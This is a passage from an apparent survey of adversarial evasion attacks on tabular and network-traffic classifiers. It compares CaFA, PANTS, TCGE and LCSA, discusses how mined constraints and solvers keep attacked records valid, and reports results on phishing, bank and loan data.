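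Numerical features also have to be divided into bins first. Ben-Tov and colleagues used four or six bins per feature when they tested this method. TabPGD, CaFA's gradient attack, changes a numerical feature by at most one thirtieth of its full range, so many of its changes stay within one bin and the rules cannot detect them.

### Freeing a few features

CaFA's projection works as follows:

1. Run TabPGD, with or without CWL0, the procedure that reduces the number of changed features.
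2. If the result satisfies all the mined rules, keep it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, count how many rules each feature's current value satisfies on its own, and sort the features from the lowest count to the highest.
4. Free the first $m$ features and fix the others at their attacked values.
5. Ask Z3 for values of the free features that satisfy the rules, the data types and a distance limit.
6. Use binary search to find the smallest $m$ that works, up to half of the features.

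The count in step 3 makes sense because a denial constraint holds as soon as one of its comparisons is false. If a feature's value satisfies few rules on its own, changing it risks breaking few rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the same procedure as Sheatsley and colleagues, who introduced the ordering, but call these features the least constrained. Sheatsley and colleagues call them the most constrained because their current values satisfy so few rules.

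Binary search works because freeing another feature never removes a solution. With ten features, CaFA can free at most five, so it needs at most three calls to Z3 per record. The search finds the smallest number of features to free only for the chosen order, and a different set of features might need fewer changes.

The distance limit in step 5 appears to apply only to the solver's correction, not to the total change. In the phishing test on TabNet, the largest change in a successful record averaged 5% of a feature's range, above TabPGD's limit of 3.3%. Comparisons with other attacks should therefore measure the distance again after projection.

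### How much the solver adds

The table gives the percentage of records that satisfied the mined rules and fooled a fully connected network, before and after the solver stage. The bank data concern customers who may buy a product, and the adult data concern people's income.

| Dataset | Attack | Denial constraints, before | Denial constraints, after | Valiant's, before | Valiant's, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
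| Phishing | PGD | 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| Phishing | TabPGD | 19.3 | 67.0 | 54.7 | 82.5 |
| Phishing | TabPGD with CWL0 | 47.4 | 58.5 | 77.7 | 87.6 |
| Bank | PGD | 4.9 | 14.1 | 54.3 | 26.9 |
| Bank | TabPGD | 9.9 | 28.4 | 66.9 | 88.5 |
| Bank | TabPGD with CWL0 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| Adult | PGD | 3.5 | 8.5 | 24.5 | 51.2 |
| Adult | TabPGD | 16.3 | 32.5 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Adult | TabPGD with CWL0 | 20.4 | 32.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |

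Under Valiant's constraints on the phishing data, the solver raised CaFA's success from 77.7% to 87.6% and that of a tuned PGD from 3.3% to 67.1%. PGD with a solver, which failed completely in 2021, can therefore work when the constraints are permissive. Under the stricter denial constraints on the same dataset, PGD with a solver reached only 2.3%, while TabPGD with a solver reached 67.0%.

CWL0 helped before the solver stage but not always after it. On the phishing data with denial constraints, about two thirds of CWL0's invalid but misclassified records were no longer misclassified after the solver corrected them, compared with about a quarter of TabPGD's. This is probably because CWL0, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a minimal change, so even a small correction can undo the misclassification.

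On the bank data, PGD's success under Valiant's constraints fell from 54.3% to 26.9% after projection. This is odd because a projection that leaves valid records alone cannot remove a success. The solver also enforces data types, which PGD ignores, so it may have changed records that satisfied the mined rules but contained impossible category values.

CaFA took roughly as long per record as PGD and less time than C-PGD or MoEvA2. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged these times over 500 records from each of the three datasets, attacking one record at a time. The solver was a notable bottleneck, but it ran faster when CWL0 had reduced the number of changed features.

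Constraint mining happens once per dataset. Sheatsley and colleagues took 7 seconds to mine Valiant's constraints from the phishing data, 3 minutes from NSL-KDD, and 76 minutes from a network dataset with 2.5 million distinct records. Dividing numerical features into ranges with their clustering method could take days, but a 1% sample of NSL-KDD gave nearly the same ranges.

### Completeness and soundness

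Mined rules can reject real records or accept impossible ones. Completeness is the share of real, unseen records that satisfy all the rules, and soundness is the share of impossible records that the rules reject.

No one has a full list of impossible records, so Ben-Tov and colleagues made some by taking real records that satisfied the mined rules and changing a value to break a rule known in advance. They then checked whether the changed records violated the mined rules. The table shows the results on 1,500 bank records. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so it is high only if both are high.

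| Rules | Number of conditions | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3,500,000 | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

The 5,000 chosen rules reject 11.7% of real bank customers. Each rule may have few exceptions, but a record has to satisfy every rule, so the exceptions add up. Some attacks therefore start from a record that already counts as invalid, and returning the original is then not a valid repair. The solver often found no solution on the bank data, where only 66.4% of CaFA's final records satisfied the rules even with CWL0.

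A soundness of 75.1% means that about a quarter of the deliberately broken records passed. But this figure depends on four reference rules, some more convincing than others. Two concern the same fact, that a customer the bank never contacted has no recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. The other two require that students be single and at most 35, and that administrative staff have a secondary education. A married student is unusual in these data but possible, so a rule set should not score higher for rejecting one.

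The choice of rules strongly affects how robust a model appears. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded against the same model on about 78% of records with a rule set whose F1 score was 13%, and on about 30% with one whose F1 score was 80%. An evaluation with mined rules should therefore report the rules' completeness and soundness along with the attack's success rate.

### A test on real phishing sites

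Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn attacked records back into working web pages. They collected 11 phishing sites from the public archive PhishTank, computed their features and ran several attacks. They then edited each page's address and code by hand to match the attacked features. In one case, the attack required a function that sends form data by email, so they placed it in a part of the code that never runs.

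CaFA's best result was 6 of the 11 sites, or about 55%. Adding the denial constraints did no better than TabPGD with CWL0 alone, which changes few features and uses no mined rules. The mined rules captured coarse facts, such as the limit on digits in an address, but missed finer relations between the proportions of different kinds of links, so the solver could satisfy every rule and still produce a page that nobody could build.

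Each of the 11 sites counts for 9 percentage points, so the study could not have detected a modest benefit. Still, it is the most direct test of the mined rules, and its results favour changing fewer features over relying on the rules.

### Solvers inside the attack

CaFA calls its solver after the gradient attack finishes. Sheatsley and colleagues first tried to enforce their rules at every iteration, but some inputs became trapped. They compared the valid set to an archipelago, in which each record sits on a small island and a short step cannot reach the next one. Rounding stalls an attack in the same way. Sheatsley and colleagues moved the solver to the end and published no measurements of the per-iteration version.

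Their solver, adapted from the classic DPLL algorithm, assigns values one at a time and backtracks when a rule can no longer hold. It could change at most 20% of the features, or two of the ten in the phishing data. Within this limit, it failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing records but could repair nearly all the records from their own attack, which changes one feature per step.

Up to 82% of PGD's outputs broke the mined rules, and enforcing the rules restored up to 34 points of model accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues took this as evidence that constraints themselves make models robust. CaFA later reached 87.6% on the phishing data, where their attacks had reached at most 60%. This suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from weaker attacks and a tight limit on repairs.

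Calling a solver at every step also takes much more computation. With ten features, running CaFA's search at each of TabPGD's 100 iterations could require 300 solver calls per record instead of three. Repairing only a copy at each step would avoid the trap but still require the extra calls.

PANTS, a system for testing network traffic classifiers, runs its main loop around the solver rather than the gradient step (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024, *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*). It first uses a standard attack such as PGD to find changes that would fool the classifier. A solver then searches for a packet sequence that comes close to the attack's result. The solver's constraints describe how features are computed from packets, what the attacker can change, and what the traffic must still do, such as keep a voice call usable.

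PANTS treats the attack's target values as further constraints, which it can add and remove. It gives priority to those with the most influence on the classifier. Suppose a flow has packets of 600, 700 and 900 bytes, and the attacker can only enlarge them. The attack's targets are an average of 900 bytes, a maximum of 1,000 and a minimum of 500. No packet can shrink to 500 bytes, so the solver finds no solution. If PANTS removes the minimum, the solver can return packets of 800, 900 and 1,000 bytes, which meet the other two targets.

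PANTS addresses both problems from 2021. Its choice of targets gives the solver information about the classifier, and the solver returns actual packets, so every statistic computed from them is consistent. Its median success rate was 35.31%, about 70% higher than Amoeba's, which learns to alter packets by trial and error, and twice BAP's, which trains a network to generate the changes. Success varied widely. Against one set of application classifiers, PANTS fooled a simple network in 81% of cases and a transformer in 99.8%.

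Jin and Apostolaki also trained classifiers on the resulting traffic, which improved the classifiers' robustness by 52.7% without reducing their accuracy. Training on ordinary PGD outputs made the classifiers less accurate on normal traffic, so invalid records can harm training as well as testing.

Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025), in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, propose a more general addition to existing attacks. Their algorithm, Tabular Constraint Guaranteed Evasion, applies the largest perturbation that breaks no constraint. It handles linear and nonlinear constraints, and they report that it adds little running time in four domains. A guarantee of validity is plausible, because the algorithm can always fall back on the original record, which is valid. No method can guarantee evasion for every record, since some have no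 valid adversarial version close enough to the original, although the paper also describes its outputs as guaranteed to evade the model.

### Learned dependencies without a solver

LCSA, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids both written rules and solvers. It passes each change on to dependent features through learned networks, then limits how unlikely the finished record may be. For numerical features, its score adds up terms of the form

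$$\frac{\left(\tilde x_j - \hat f_j(\tilde x_{PA_j})\right)^2}{2\hat\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is the attacked value, $\hat f_j(\tilde x_{PA_j})$ is the value predicted from the feature's inputs, and $\hat\sigma_j$ is the typical size of the prediction error in the training data. A deviation of 0.3 adds 4.5 to the score if the typical error is 0.1, but only 0.045 if it is 1. Categorical features contribute according to how improbable the chosen category is. LCSA averages the score over ten sets of networks.

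The attack may raise this score by at most a fixed amount $\gamma$ above the original record's score. In the main experiments, $\gamma$ is the median score of the training records. For the first 4 of its 20 iterations, LCSA optimizes only for misclassification. It then adds a penalty whose weight grows while the score exceeds the limit, and at the end it discards any record still over the limit. With a fixed penalty weight, the share of LCLD records within the limit fell from 97.2% to 68.7%.

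Networks had the lowest robust accuracy under LCSA in 45 of 50 comparisons with other attacks, but those comparisons used the learned score to measure validity. Zhou and colleagues also checked the attacks' outputs against explicit rules, before any final repair. The table gives the percentage of records that broke at least one rule, averaged over five networks with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5.

| Attack | URL | LCLD | CTU-13 | WiDS | Malware |
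|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.4 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 45.6 | 25.2 |
| CaFA | 23.6 | 52.1 | 63.2 | 42.3 | 22.1 |
| CAPGD | 25.7 | 48.9 | 65.7 | 34.6 | 18.7 |
| LCSA | 4.1 | 22.6 | 51.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 |

LCSA broke the fewest rules on every dataset, though CaFA's figures presumably leave out its solver stage. More than a fifth of LCSA's loan records (LCLD) and half of its botnet records (CTU-13) were still invalid. A learned network can predict an instalment to within a small error, but the true formula allows no error beyond rounding. LCSA's robust accuracy on these two datasets may therefore understate how robust the models are to valid adversarial records. Where the exact rules are available, recomputation or a solver could correct LCSA's outputs before the final check.
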